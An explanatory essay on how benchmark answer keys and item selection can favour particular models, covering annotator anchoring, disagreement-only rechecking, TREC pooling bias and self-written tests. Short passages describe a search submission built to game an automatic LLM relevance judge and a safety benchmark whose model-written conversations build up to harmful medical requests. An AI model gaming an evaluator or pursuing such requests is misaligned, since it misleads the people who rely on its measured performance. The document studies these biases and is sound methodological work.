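The remedy is for experts to recheck a random sample of the undisputed items as well, which is enough to estimate how many wrong keys remain. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements. For an unbiased estimate, it says, laboratories have to settle cases with a reference standard and apply that standard to at least some of the people on whom the two tests agree.

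In the benchmark example, A agrees with 860 keys, 5 of which are wrong. Suppose the experts recheck all 140 disputed items and a random 200 of the 860 undisputed ones. Each item in the sample stands for 4.3 undisputed items. If the experts find one wrong key in the sample, they estimate that A answered 4.3 of the 860 incorrectly. Adding the 45 disputed items that A answered correctly gives an estimated accuracy of 90.1 percent, close to the true figure of 90 percent.

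Correcting only the one key and then scoring A as usual would leave the other four wrong keys counting in its favour, so the correction has to apply to the whole group from which the sample came. The same sample can adjust B's score, with each item again counting 4.3 times, but the experts must check whether B gained or lost a point on each wrong key.

When wrong keys are rare, the sample has to be fairly large to catch any. If 5 of the 860 undisputed items have wrong keys, a sample of 200 has about a one-in-four chance of containing none of them, and the estimate for A would then stay at 90.5 percent. Even a sample with no wrong keys is useful, because it means there are probably no more than about 11 among the undisputed items, which would add at most about 1.1 points to A's score.

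Hawkins and colleagues give formulas for this approach and test them on a made-up case with 3,000 medical samples. A new test and an imperfect reference test are both positive on 1,800 samples and both negative on 400. The tests disagree on the other 800, of which 600 are positive only on the new test and 200 only on the reference test. A perfect resolver checks 200 random samples from each of the four groups, and Hawkins and colleagues weight the results by group size.

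The new test's estimated sensitivity is 95.6 percent, with a margin of error of 1.4 points. A simple comparison with the reference test gives 90 percent. Resolving only the disagreements, with the same infection rates in each group, would give 98.6 percent. The sampling plan uses 800 resolver tests, while checking the new test directly against the resolver would take about 1,450 to reach the same precision.

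Using the chlamydia data, Alonzo and Pepe found that retesting only half of the samples that both tests had called negative increased the standard error of the sensitivity estimate by 15 percent. They expect that laboratories will usually still retest every sample that is positive only on the new test, since there are relatively few of these. Benchmark builders can similarly recheck all the disputed items, where most of the errors are, and use the rest of their budget to recheck a sample of the others.

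Sampling cannot correct for experts who defer to the model. They would wrongly change keys on disputed items and might also approve wrong keys on undisputed ones, where the model agrees with the key. This is why the FDA requires a reference standard to resolve disagreements. Benchmark builders can at least mix disputed and undisputed items in random order and withhold the model's answers, so that experts can't tell which keys the model disputed.

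## How far do annotators follow a model whose answer they can see?

Most of the unfair lead in the last example came from experts who accepted a model's wrong answers. People who see a suggested answer before making their own judgement tend to move toward it, an effect called anchoring that psychologists have studied since the 1970s. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much anchoring can add to a model's score.

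Schroeder and colleagues mainly used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Annotators chose from 20 tags, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", and could give an excerpt several tags or none. A control group worked without suggestions. Three other groups saw GPT-4's tags, one as a line of text, one as the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, and one as options already highlighted on the form. A fifth group saw tags from Llama 3.1 70B as text. The researchers partly repeated the experiment on 200 excerpts from conversations held before Boston's 2021 mayoral election. In all, 410 crowd workers took part, each in only one condition.

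Five people annotated each excerpt in each condition, and a tag went into that condition's answer key if at least three of them chose it. The researchers scored the models' tags against each key.

They used the F1 score, which suits labels that apply to few items. In the unassisted key, only 4 of the 200 excerpts had the tag "Basing decisions on data", so a model that never used this tag would be 98 percent accurate on it. F1 instead combines precision, the share of the model's tags that match the key, with recall, the share of the key's tags that the model finds:

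F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the key gives a tag to 20 excerpts and the model gives it to 40, including 15 of those 20. Precision is 37.5 percent, recall is 75 percent and F1 is 0.5. A model that never used the tag would have an F1 of 0.

GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 and Llama 0.44 when scored against the key from unassisted annotators. Both averaged 0.79 when each was scored against keys from people who had seen its tags as text. The models' tags were the same in both comparisons.

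The effect was largest where a model and the unassisted annotators had disagreed most. GPT-4's score on a tag for trust in community organisations rose from 0.28 to 0.82. Its score on a tag for discussion of life after the pandemic was already 0.81 and did not change.

### Why five annotators are not enough

Schroeder and colleagues also counted how many of GPT-4's tags the annotators adopted, with stricter and looser voting rules.

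| Annotators who had to choose the tag | GPT-4's tags adopted, no suggestions | GPT-4's tags adopted, suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges across the three ways of showing the tags are narrow, so telling people that the tags came from AI did little to stop them from following the tags. Highlighting the tags on the form produced the most unanimous decisions.

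A majority vote cancels out independent mistakes, but it amplifies the effect of a suggestion that pushes all five annotators in the same direction. If each annotator has a 30 percent chance of choosing a doubtful tag unaided, at least three of the five will choose it 16 percent of the time. If the suggestion raises each annotator's chance to 60 percent, the tag wins a majority 68 percent of the time.

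High agreement therefore doesn't show that the annotators are right, because five people who rely on the same suggestion will agree even when it is wrong. The annotators who saw suggestions also felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions that tested their understanding and worked no faster.

The suggestions may have improved the labels. Choosing among 20 tags is tedious, and people may have overlooked some that GPT-4 found. With suggestions, the tag "Basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts to 19, and nobody can be certain which number is closer to the truth, because the tags are a matter of interpretation. So the rise from 0.47 to 0.79 measures how far the key moved towards the model, but not how much of that movement was error. Schroeder and colleagues add that crowd workers may be especially easy to influence, and that specialists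 might reject more suggestions.

### Experts and trained annotators

An earlier, much smaller experiment suggests that specialists also follow a model's labels. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign 20 topics to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert worked on one interview unaided and on another with GPT-4's topics already marked. GPT-4 had a precision of 44.0 percent and a recall of 57.7 percent when measured against the unaided labels, and 71.4 and 79.5 percent against the aided ones. This corresponds to a rise in F1 from about 0.50 to 0.75, close to the result with crowd workers.

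Four experts and four interviews make a very small sample, but agreement with GPT-4 was higher with suggestions for every expert and on every interview. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, unlike the crowd workers.

Choi and colleagues had earlier asked the same experts to draw up the list of topics. The two who started from GPT-4's list mostly merged or deleted its entries and ended up with 12 topics, while the two who worked unaided found 27. The final list agreed on by all four had five topics that were not on GPT-4's list, including policing and surveillance. Starting from a model's suggestions can thus lead people to overlook what the model left out.

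None of this shows whether aided labels are worse, or whether they favour one model over another. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested both before the era of large language models, using parsers. A parser is a program that works out the grammar of a sentence by linking each word to the word it depends on. In "she reads books", for example, "books" depends on "reads" as its object.

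The annotators were five MIT students with two months of training and several months of experience. For each of 360 sentences, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and another corrected it. A third student corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. The students correcting drafts did not know whether a draft came from a person or a program. The table gives the share of words for which each parser's analysis matched each of the three resulting answer keys.

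| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Written and corrected by people | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers are nearly tied on the human key, but each leads by more than 3 points on the key that people made from its output. Each also scores 2 to 3 points higher on the key made from the other's output than on the human key, because the two parsers share some mistakes. A benchmark built this way would favour the model that drafted the key and, to a lesser extent, models that resemble it.

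The fifth student then ranked the competing answers wherever the keys differed, without knowing their sources. The judges preferred the human key to the parser-based ones in 57 to 64 percent of cases, so the higher scores came with somewhat worse labels.

Other work with trained annotators found no loss of quality. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023), four people annotated Czech sentences with 95.0 percent accuracy when they corrected a parser's output and 94.5 percent when they started from scratch. That difference could easily be due to chance.

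The parser can still score differently against two equally accurate keys. The parser in that experiment was about 91 percent accurate. If a key were 95 percent correct and all its errors were ones that annotators had accepted from the parser, the parser would score 96 percent against it. If the key's errors were unrelated to the parser, it would score about 86 or 87 percent.

A check by two pathologists for *Digital Registrar*, a system that extracts data from cancer pathology reports, offers some evidence against strong anchoring. They first corrected drafts by a language model, then annotated 196 cases again without the drafts. Their agreement with each other hardly changed, although it should have fallen if the drafts had pulled both of them towards the same answers. Much of this work consists of copying facts from a report into fixed categories, which probably leaves less room for influence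 than interpreting a conversation. The check also did not measure how the model scores against each version of the key.

### Suggestions that are plainly wrong

When a question has a checkable answer, researchers can plant errors and count how many of them people catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 crowd workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and asked whether a figure supposedly produced by an AI was correct for each table. The workers caught 82 percent of errors such as mixed-up digits and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong part of the table. They caught only 31 percent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

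Every worker saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many would have made the same mistakes without them. Workers with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures than sceptics did. This is a concern for benchmark builders, who often recruit annotators from their own field. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference.

Doctors also follow wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3 percent and 45.5 percent correctly.

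Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six written cases, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. The group whose ChatGPT recommendations contained planted errors in three of the cases scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the group whose recommendations were unaltered.

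Neither medical experiment had a group without advice, so some of each gap reflects how much correct suggestions helped. Experts who recheck a benchmark may also have more time than these doctors did, but they often face harder cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that experts agreed with one another on 93 percent of the texts that language models labelled alike, and on 60 percent of those the models labelled differently. Disagreement sampling therefore gives annotators many of the items they are least sure how to judge.

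### What blinding involves

Blinding annotators means hiding the model's answer and the reason the item was chosen. Hiding the answer keeps annotators from anchoring on it, but they then have to solve each item themselves, which would have more than doubled the working time of Choi and colleagues' experts. Benchmark builders also have to stop annotators from asking a chatbot on their own, because they would then anchor on its answer.

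Annotators should not know which items the model disputed either. On a true-or-false item, someone who sees the key and knows that a model disputed it also knows the model's answer. On other items, the dispute still suggests that the key is wrong. Builders have to remove such hints from file names, the order of items and the instructions, and it is easy to miss one. In one test, *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus* withheld a model's verdicts from the two experts, but acknowledges that their sheet still showed which model had produced each item.

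Removing the flags does little if annotators see only disputed items, because they will soon notice how many keys are wrong. In the last section's example, about a third of the disputed keys were wrong. Mixing in the sample of 200 undisputed items lowers the share to about one in seven, but annotators then have 340 items to check instead of 140. Builders can also use the extra items to see whether annotators change too many correct keys.

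Seeing the old key can also bias annotators, in this case against the model. Berzak and colleagues' students kept 94.8 percent of a fellow student's analysis when they corrected it. When two students each analysed a sentence from scratch, they agreed on only 88.3 percent of the words. The two figures come from different sets of texts, but the gap suggests that people defer to each other's drafts too. Hiding the model's answer while showing the key may therefore preserve some wrong keys, so the fairest procedure is to hide both.

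Builders should also make it as much work to keep an answer in the key as to change it. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions than workers who didn't. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the answers and another supply the corrections.

Even perfect blinding does not change which items annotators are given. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from chatbots without seeing the labels that language models had given. But the researchers had used one model's scores to choose the responses the experts rated, and they say the sample was not meant to show how common each kind of response is. Likewise, a blinded recheck of only the items that model A disputed still has the one-sided bias described in the previous section.

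### Keeping the benefit of the model's answer

Hiding the model's output has a drawback, because a model sometimes finds what people miss. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset from the language-learning company Duolingo that labels what a sentence reveals about its speaker. For many labels, the original annotators had found only about half of the sentences the label applied to. For example, they had overlooked the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign of a vegetarian speaker, but a model flagged it.

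Seeing a model's reasoning can help people more than seeing only its answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists were given 20 cases to diagnose. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. A diagnosis with little or no explanation added 5.0 points, which could be due to chance. Part of the difference between the two kinds of help arose because GPT-4 was right on 16 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it did not.

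When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, about 30 percent of the radiologists' answers matched it, whether or not they were shown its reasoning. Some of the radiologists might have made the same mistake without seeing GPT-4's answer. In the last section, deference at about this rate accounted for most of model A's 6-point lead. So showing annotators the model's reasoning can make an answer key more accurate overall while the remaining errors still favour the model.

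One way to keep the benefit of showing annotators the model's answer is to have them commit to their own first, then see the model's and decide whether to change theirs. Gao and colleagues did this with a set that had about two disputed items for every undisputed one. A senior expert reviewed some of the remaining disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. Gao and colleagues still warn that the resulting set is deliberately difficult and not an unbiased sample.

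Having annotators answer before they see the model's answer doesn't ensure that their final answer is better than their first. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after they used AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and fell for 26, and the students did not seem able to tell helpful influence from harmful. Answering first can also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions helped doctors little once they had formed their own hypotheses. The main advantage of the method is that it records both answers, so builders can score the model against each and ask someone who has not seen the model's output to examine the items where annotators switched to the model's answer.

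Another way is to show annotators several answers without saying where they came from. In Berzak and colleagues' experiment, the judges ranked options shown in random order, so they could not favour a source. For a disputed benchmark item, the options could be the old key, the model's answer, an independent expert's answer and "none of these". If the model's argument is included, the other answers need arguments of similar length and style, or annotators will recognise the model's.

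The answers should come from different sources. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, one group saw GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses in order. When the first diagnosis was wrong, between 63 and 80 percent of the radiologists' answers matched it. The researchers suspect that a long list gives the impression that nothing is missing.

Berzak and colleagues propose saving time by having people review the answers that several parsers agree on and work out the rest from scratch. In their data, judges usually had little or no preference for the human key over answers that both parsers gave and a reviewer approved. This might be good enough for training data, but in a benchmark it leaves the models' shared mistakes in the key, so people would still need to answer a random sample of the agreed items from scratch.

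## What if the model decides which cases can enter the benchmark at all?

Blinding annotators doesn't help with cases that never reach them. Suppose a website wants to test classifier A, which flags harmful messages. Of 10,000 messages, 100 are harmful. Classifier A flags 100 messages, and 70 of them are harmful, so its true recall is 70 percent.

If people label only the messages that A flagged, they find 70 harmful ones. A flagged all 70, so its measured recall is 100 percent. The 30 harmful messages it missed are among the 9,900 that nobody read. Builders work this way because harmful messages are rare, and labelling 1,000 messages at random would turn up only about ten.

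Keeping a model's failures lowers its score, but this kind of selection raises the score and can make a better classifier look worse. Suppose classifier B finds 85 of the 100 harmful messages, including 58 of the 70 that A found and 27 of the 30 it missed. On the labelled messages, B's recall is 58 out of 70, or 83 percent, compared with 100 percent for A. If the builders also assume unlabelled messages are harmless, they will count B's 27 extra finds as false alarms.

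Using more classifiers to choose the messages reduces the problem. If two classifiers each find 70 of 100 harmful messages and their misses are independent, together they find 91. Each then has a measured recall of 70/91, or 77 percent. An equally good classifier that did not help choose the messages scores about 70 percent, so helping to choose them adds about 7 points. With three such classifiers, the advantage falls to about 2 points. But if all the classifiers used to choose the messages miss the same 30, each scores 100 percent, no matter how many classifiers are used.

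### Pooling in tests of search systems

The best-studied example comes from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of workshops that has tested search systems every year since 1992. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) describes how TREC's organisers decide which documents people judge. For each topic, a description of what a searcher wants, each team submits its system's ranked list of documents. The organisers merge the top documents from these lists, often the first 100, into a pool. People judge whether each document in the pool is relevant, and the organisers count all other documents as irrelevant.

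Judging every document would take far too much work. One TREC collection, AQUAINT, has over a million news articles. For each topic, its organisers pooled the top 55 documents from each of 50 submitted lists, called runs. Because the runs overlapped, the pools averaged 756 documents, less than 0.1 percent of the collection.

Counting unjudged documents as irrelevant is reasonable if many different systems have contributed to the pool and it is deep enough to contain nearly all the relevant documents. But it can put a new system at a disadvantage, because people have judged the top documents of every contributing system, while the new system may return relevant documents that nobody has judged.

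This can lower a new system's score considerably. The usual measure, average precision, takes the precision at each rank where a relevant document appears and averages it over all known relevant documents. If a topic has three relevant documents and a system ranks them first, second and third, it scores 1. If nobody judged the first one, the answer key lists only the other two. Precision is then 1/2 at the second rank and 2/3 at the third, and the score falls to 0.58.

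In *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, Zobel (1998) measured this effect by scoring each run twice, once with all the judgements and once without the relevant documents that only that run had added to the pool. The second score estimates what the run would have received if it had not contributed to the pool. According to Buckley and colleagues, the average difference was 0.5 percent of the score for the 1996 collection, TREC-5, and 2.2 percent for TREC-3. Zobel also found that the pools had missed many relevant documents, so the systems' measured recall was probably too high.

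Later researchers made the test stricter by removing the documents that only one team's runs had contributed, since runs from the same team often return the same documents. The average difference in scores was 0.8 percent for the main TREC-8 collection, but 6.3 and 8.0 percent for two collections that tested searches across languages. Differences of one or two percent are small enough to ignore, because scores change that much when different people judge the documents.

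An average can hide a large effect on an unusual system. Buckley had contributed a run to AQUAINT that searched for words common in relevant documents from an older collection with the same topics, rather than relying on the words in the topic's title. It added 2,750 documents to the pool, including 405 relevant ones that no other run had contributed. Its mean average precision was 0.266, slightly above the median, but would have been 0.202, almost a quarter lower, without these documents in the key. The next largest loss was 12 percent, and no other run lost more than 8 percent.

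Buckley and colleagues traced this loss to a bias that the other systems shared. Most of them ranked documents containing the title words first, and in such a large collection these documents filled the pool. On average, a title word appeared in 72 percent of the documents judged relevant in AQUAINT, compared with 59 percent in the older collection, and the figure was higher in AQUAINT for 48 of the 50 topics. Relevant documents that used other words had probably been left out of the pool.

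Removing one team's documents can't reveal a blind spot that all the teams share. A 2005 TREC collection of 25 million web pages did fairly well on this test, with an average difference of 3.9 percent. But nearly all its contributors had searched for title words, and each title word appeared in about nine out of ten documents judged relevant. Buckley and colleagues consider the collection suitable for comparing systems that rely on title words but warn that it may be unfair to other systems.

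A better check is to search for missing cases with a method that none of the contributors used. Buckley and colleagues did this on a smaller web collection from TREC-8, again using words from documents already judged relevant. People judged the first 15 new documents for each topic and found less than one relevant document per topic on average, so the pool for that collection had apparently missed little.

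### Pools and judgements made with language models

Newer search systems have the same problem. Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, tested eleven systems on four datasets. Ten used embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings, and one used only keywords. For each of the six families of systems in turn, the researchers removed the documents that only that family had found.

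The effect depended on the dataset. On TREC-COVID, a collection of research papers, one system lost 0.055 points on a scale from 0 to 1, where scores are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. The largest loss was 0.033 on a set of financial questions and 0.012 or less on the other two datasets. Across all four datasets, 19 comparisons between two systems put them in the wrong order.

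Nelson and colleagues suggest having a language model judge every document that a new system adds to the pool. This corrected all 19 errors, which was guaranteed because it restored the full pool they had used as the standard. It is also cheap enough to repeat for each new system, which human judging usually isn't. But relevant documents that no system finds still never enter the pool.

With this method, the result also depends on the model that judges the documents. When Nelson and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's judgements with human ones, 78 to 91 percent of system pairs ranked in the same order under both, depending on the dataset. Most disagreements involved systems so close in performance that the human order was uncertain.

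Human judging can leave large gaps when a topic has many relevant documents. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* reports that the previous year's assessors ran out of time and left too many relevant results unjudged for the collection to score new systems safely. Organisers still test for this by leaving teams out of the pool. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025) reports slight instability when a team was removed, attributes it to having only four teams in the pool, and expects no problems with reusing the collection.

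A model can also narrow the pool before people see it. In one part of an experiment in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), assessors did not see passages that UMBRELA, a model-based judge, had rated irrelevant, which cut the number they had to judge by roughly 40 percent. UMBRELA was more lenient than the human assessors, which makes it less likely to discard relevant passages, but people could not restore any it discarded. A search system that used UMBRELA to rank its results would lose nothing from these omissions, because it would rank the same passages low.

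If a model judges the whole pool, it can favour systems that rank documents as it would. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) notes that many researchers have warned about this but few have tested it. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) did so in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, using two earlier TREC collections. They built rankings from the human judgements, deliberately made some of these rankings worse by swapping good and bad results, and compared them with rankings by language models.

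| Ranking | Score from people | Score from Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible order by human judgements | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| The same order with four results swapped | 0.713 | 0.783 |
| Ranked by FLAN-T5-XXL | 0.712 | 0.926 |
| Ranked by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |

The second and third rankings are equally good by human standards, but Gemini 1.5 Pro scores the third, which FLAN-T5-XXL produced, 0.143 points higher. FLAN-T5-XXL is not a Gemini model, so the advantage is not limited to one model line. Some of the gap would appear with any judge that disagreed with the original assessors, because the first two rankings were built from their judgements. The experiment therefore shows that models agree with one another about relevance, but not that the judge recognised and preferred another model's work.

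A system can also exploit a known judge. Balog and colleagues describe a case, reported by Clarke and Dietz, in which a submission designed to do this ranked fifth under automatic judging at TREC 2024 but 28th under human judging. Clarke and Dietz argue in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) that the evidence does not support replacing human assessors with models.

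Using UMBRELA inside a search system can improve the system's results. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), reordering submitted results with UMBRELA raised the scores human judges gave them. The paper warns that UMBRELA cannot then evaluate those results, because the system and the test would be using the same procedure.

### Keeping the questions that models refuse

A safety benchmark can also leave out the cases that most models handle badly. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese. Five models wrote 3,350 harmful questions based on the Japan Medical Association's ethical guidelines, and five other models, from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen lines, answered them. The builders kept a question if at least two of the five refused, detecting refusals from phrases such as "I cannot answer".

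They kept 1,935 questions and discarded 1,415. A refusal is some evidence that a question is harmful, and some of the discarded questions probably were harmless. But others may have been harmful questions that four or five of the models answered. Those answers would be serious failures, but the benchmark cannot count them because the questions were removed.

Under this rule, a model's refusal can add a question but never remove one. Li's proof therefore applies with the signs reversed, and a model's own vote cannot lower its refusal rate on the kept questions. But the finished benchmark scores a different set of answers. Models turned the questions into conversations that lead up to the harmful request over several turns, and DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 10. So any advantage depends on whether a model that refuses a direct question also responds safely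 in the longer conversation.

Liu and colleagues checked for this bias by comparing 15 models from the five families with three models from other developers (Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2).

| Models | Number of models | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
| Outside the five families | 3 | 6.17 |
| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |

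The 15 models average about 7.3, or 1.1 points more than the outside models. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the strong safety training of the Claude and GPT models. They point out that two of the five families score below the outside models, and that the difference between the two groups of models is not statistically significant (p = 0.30).

This comparison can't separate bias from real differences in safety. Family averages span more than 3 points, so a bias of half a point would be hard to see. Gemini's low score doesn't rule out a bias either, because Gemini might have scored even lower without the filter. With only three outside models, the estimated difference between the groups could be anywhere from 0.03 to 2.11 points. Without Claude and GPT, the remaining eight models average less than the outside models, but removing the two highest-scoring families would shrink the gap whatever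 its cause.

Only one model, Claude Sonnet 4, both filtered the questions and appears in the results. It scored 9.06, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 9.36. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that filtering gave Sonnet 4 no advantage, but Opus 4.1 is the stronger model and would probably have scored higher even if filtering had helped Sonnet 4.

Comparing the same models on different questions would be more useful. Only one of the other four models refused some of the questions, so those stayed in the benchmark only because Claude refused them too. If Claude models do better on those questions than on the rest, and models from other developers don't, the filter has probably helped Claude. The builders could make this comparison using the refusals they recorded.

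Liu and colleagues did something similar to check whether models benefit from conversations that their own family wrote. They compared 300 such conversations with 300 by other families, after adjusting for each model's average score and each question's difficulty. Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on Claude's conversations, while Gemini and Qwen showed no clear difference. Here the writer's job was to get a model to misbehave, so Claude's result may mean that Claude is good at finding its own weaknesses. The comparison does not measure the effect of the filter.

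### Tests that a model writes

When a model writes an ordinary test, it can leave out whatever it finds hard. Xu and colleagues looked for this in machine translation with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. In the main experiment, each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages (Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish). All three models then translated the texts into English, and the model that wrote each text graded its translations.

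The researchers converted the grades into ranks and defined self-bias as a model's average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests. Lower ranks are better, so a negative number means that a model does better on its own test. Claude's average rank was 1.12 on its own test, 1.56 on Gemini's and 1.78 on GPT-4.1's, which gives:

1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78) / 2 = −0.55

To separate writing from grading, Xu and colleagues also had an independent program, MetricX-QE, grade the translations. In a third version, the models graded translations of human-written texts. The table shows how many places each model gained on its own test.

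| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Graded the translations | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Wrote the texts and graded the translations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Writing the texts gives each model a smaller advantage than grading does. The middle row uses different texts, so you can't simply add the figures together. The measure may also exaggerate the bias, because it treats the other two models' tests as neutral. If Gemini's and GPT-4.1's tests favour the models that wrote them, they lower Claude's rank, which makes its rank on its own test look better by comparison.

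A model that writes the test texts gets part of its advantage from avoiding difficult material. Gemini's translation had an error score of 8.49 when Gemini wrote only a Bemba text, and 2.73 when it also had to supply a reference translation. The other two models improved much less, from 5.33 to 4.76 for GPT-4.1 and from 4.07 to 3.89 for Claude. A model that has to provide the answers seems to choose texts it can translate, much as a test set selected by a classifier contains only the cases the classifier found.

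Models also repeat themselves in languages they know poorly. About 22 percent of Gemini's texts contained long repetitions, and Gemini was better than the other models at cleaning these up in translation. The bias was much smaller, at most 0.15 places, when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara. Using the 50 most varied texts instead of the 50 most repetitive ones also reduced the advantage a model gained from writing the texts. It fell from 0.24 to 0.17 places for Gemini and from 0.30 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1, and disappeared for Claude.

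These models are close in ability, so their order is easy to change. They largely agreed when they ranked three weaker open models on Bemba texts, although GPT-4.1 favoured one of the three.

*AutoCodeBench* shows how hard it is to check for this bias afterwards. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote real code into complete solutions, wrote test inputs, and then wrote the problem descriptions. Software ran the solutions to obtain the expected outputs. A smaller model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, tried each problem ten times, and the builders dropped those it always solved. DeepSeek-R1 then rejected problems whose tests did not match their descriptions.

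The builders used only DeepSeek models so that any bias would not favour other developers. They also hoped that filtering out problems a DeepSeek model could solve would offset the advantage of having DeepSeek models write and check them. They report the share of problems each model solved on its first attempt, using a sample of 3,600 problems in six programming languages.

| Model | Before filtering | After dropping easy problems | After DeepSeek-R1's check | Total change |
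|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1% | 25.7% | 31.6% | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 28.7% | 36.2% | −12.7 |
| o3 | 46.4% | 28.1% | 34.9% | −11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4% | 31.6% | 38.7% | −12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9% | 17.1% | 22.0% | −17.9 |

The filter for easy problems lowered DeepSeek-V3 from third place to fourth, behind o3, and no other ranks changed. DeepSeek-R1 gained the most from its own check, 7.5 points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 7, and chance could explain the difference. Over both steps, the two DeepSeek models lost an average of 14.1 points and the other three lost an average of 14.0, so the steps gave DeepSeek no visible advantage overall.

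But DeepSeek-V3 had already written all the problems before the stage shown in the table's first column. If it favoured code that DeepSeek models handle well, those models have that advantage at every stage, so comparing the stages can't reveal it. The figures in *AutoCodeBench* therefore support its builders' view that any bias from the filtering is slight, but not that any bias from the writing is. To measure the effect of the writing, the builders would have to give the same original code to another developer's model and score all five models on the problems it wrote.

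## Does beating the model that set the test show progress?

Developers often collect the cases their current model gets wrong and test the next model on them. Suppose a company's chatbot mishandles 100 of 10,000 conversations, and the company turns those 100 into a test. The old model scores 0 percent on it. The new model handles 60 of the conversations well, so it scores 60 percent.

The new model may still be no better overall. If it mishandles 60 of the 9,900 conversations that the old model got right, an error rate of 0.6 percent, it fails 100 of the 10,000, just as the old model did. The test includes all of the old model's failures but leaves out any that only the new model makes. A new model therefore tends to look better on such a test even if it is no better, which can be called the successor effect. Model B had the same advantage on model A's failures in the earlier example.

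Models can get worse at easy cases when developers concentrate on hard ones. In *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo trained small image classifiers on datasets with extra hard images added. They measured an image's difficulty by how often a range of other models misclassified it. Some classifiers did worse on the easy images, especially when the training set had few of them left. A test made only of hard images would not have shown this.

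### Running the same model twice

Even the old model usually does better the second time on items it failed. Suppose it answers 500 of 1,000 items correctly every time, 300 half the time and 200 never. The builder runs it once and keeps only the items it gets wrong. That leaves the 200 it never gets right and about 150 of the 300 it sometimes does, about 350 in total. On a second run, it answers about 75 of those 150 correctly and scores about 21 percent, even though the model hasn't changed.

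In general, let p be the model's chance of answering an item correctly, and let E stand for the average over all the original items. An item stays in the test with probability 1 − p, and the model then passes it on a fresh run with probability p. For a large set of items, its expected score on the second run is therefore about:

E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

In the example, this is 0.075 / 0.35, or 21.4 percent. The score stays at zero only if the model's result never changes on any item.

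Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. When people select unusually bad results, some of them were due to bad luck that doesn't repeat. The students with the lowest marks on one exam tend to do a little better on the next, even if they have learned nothing in between.

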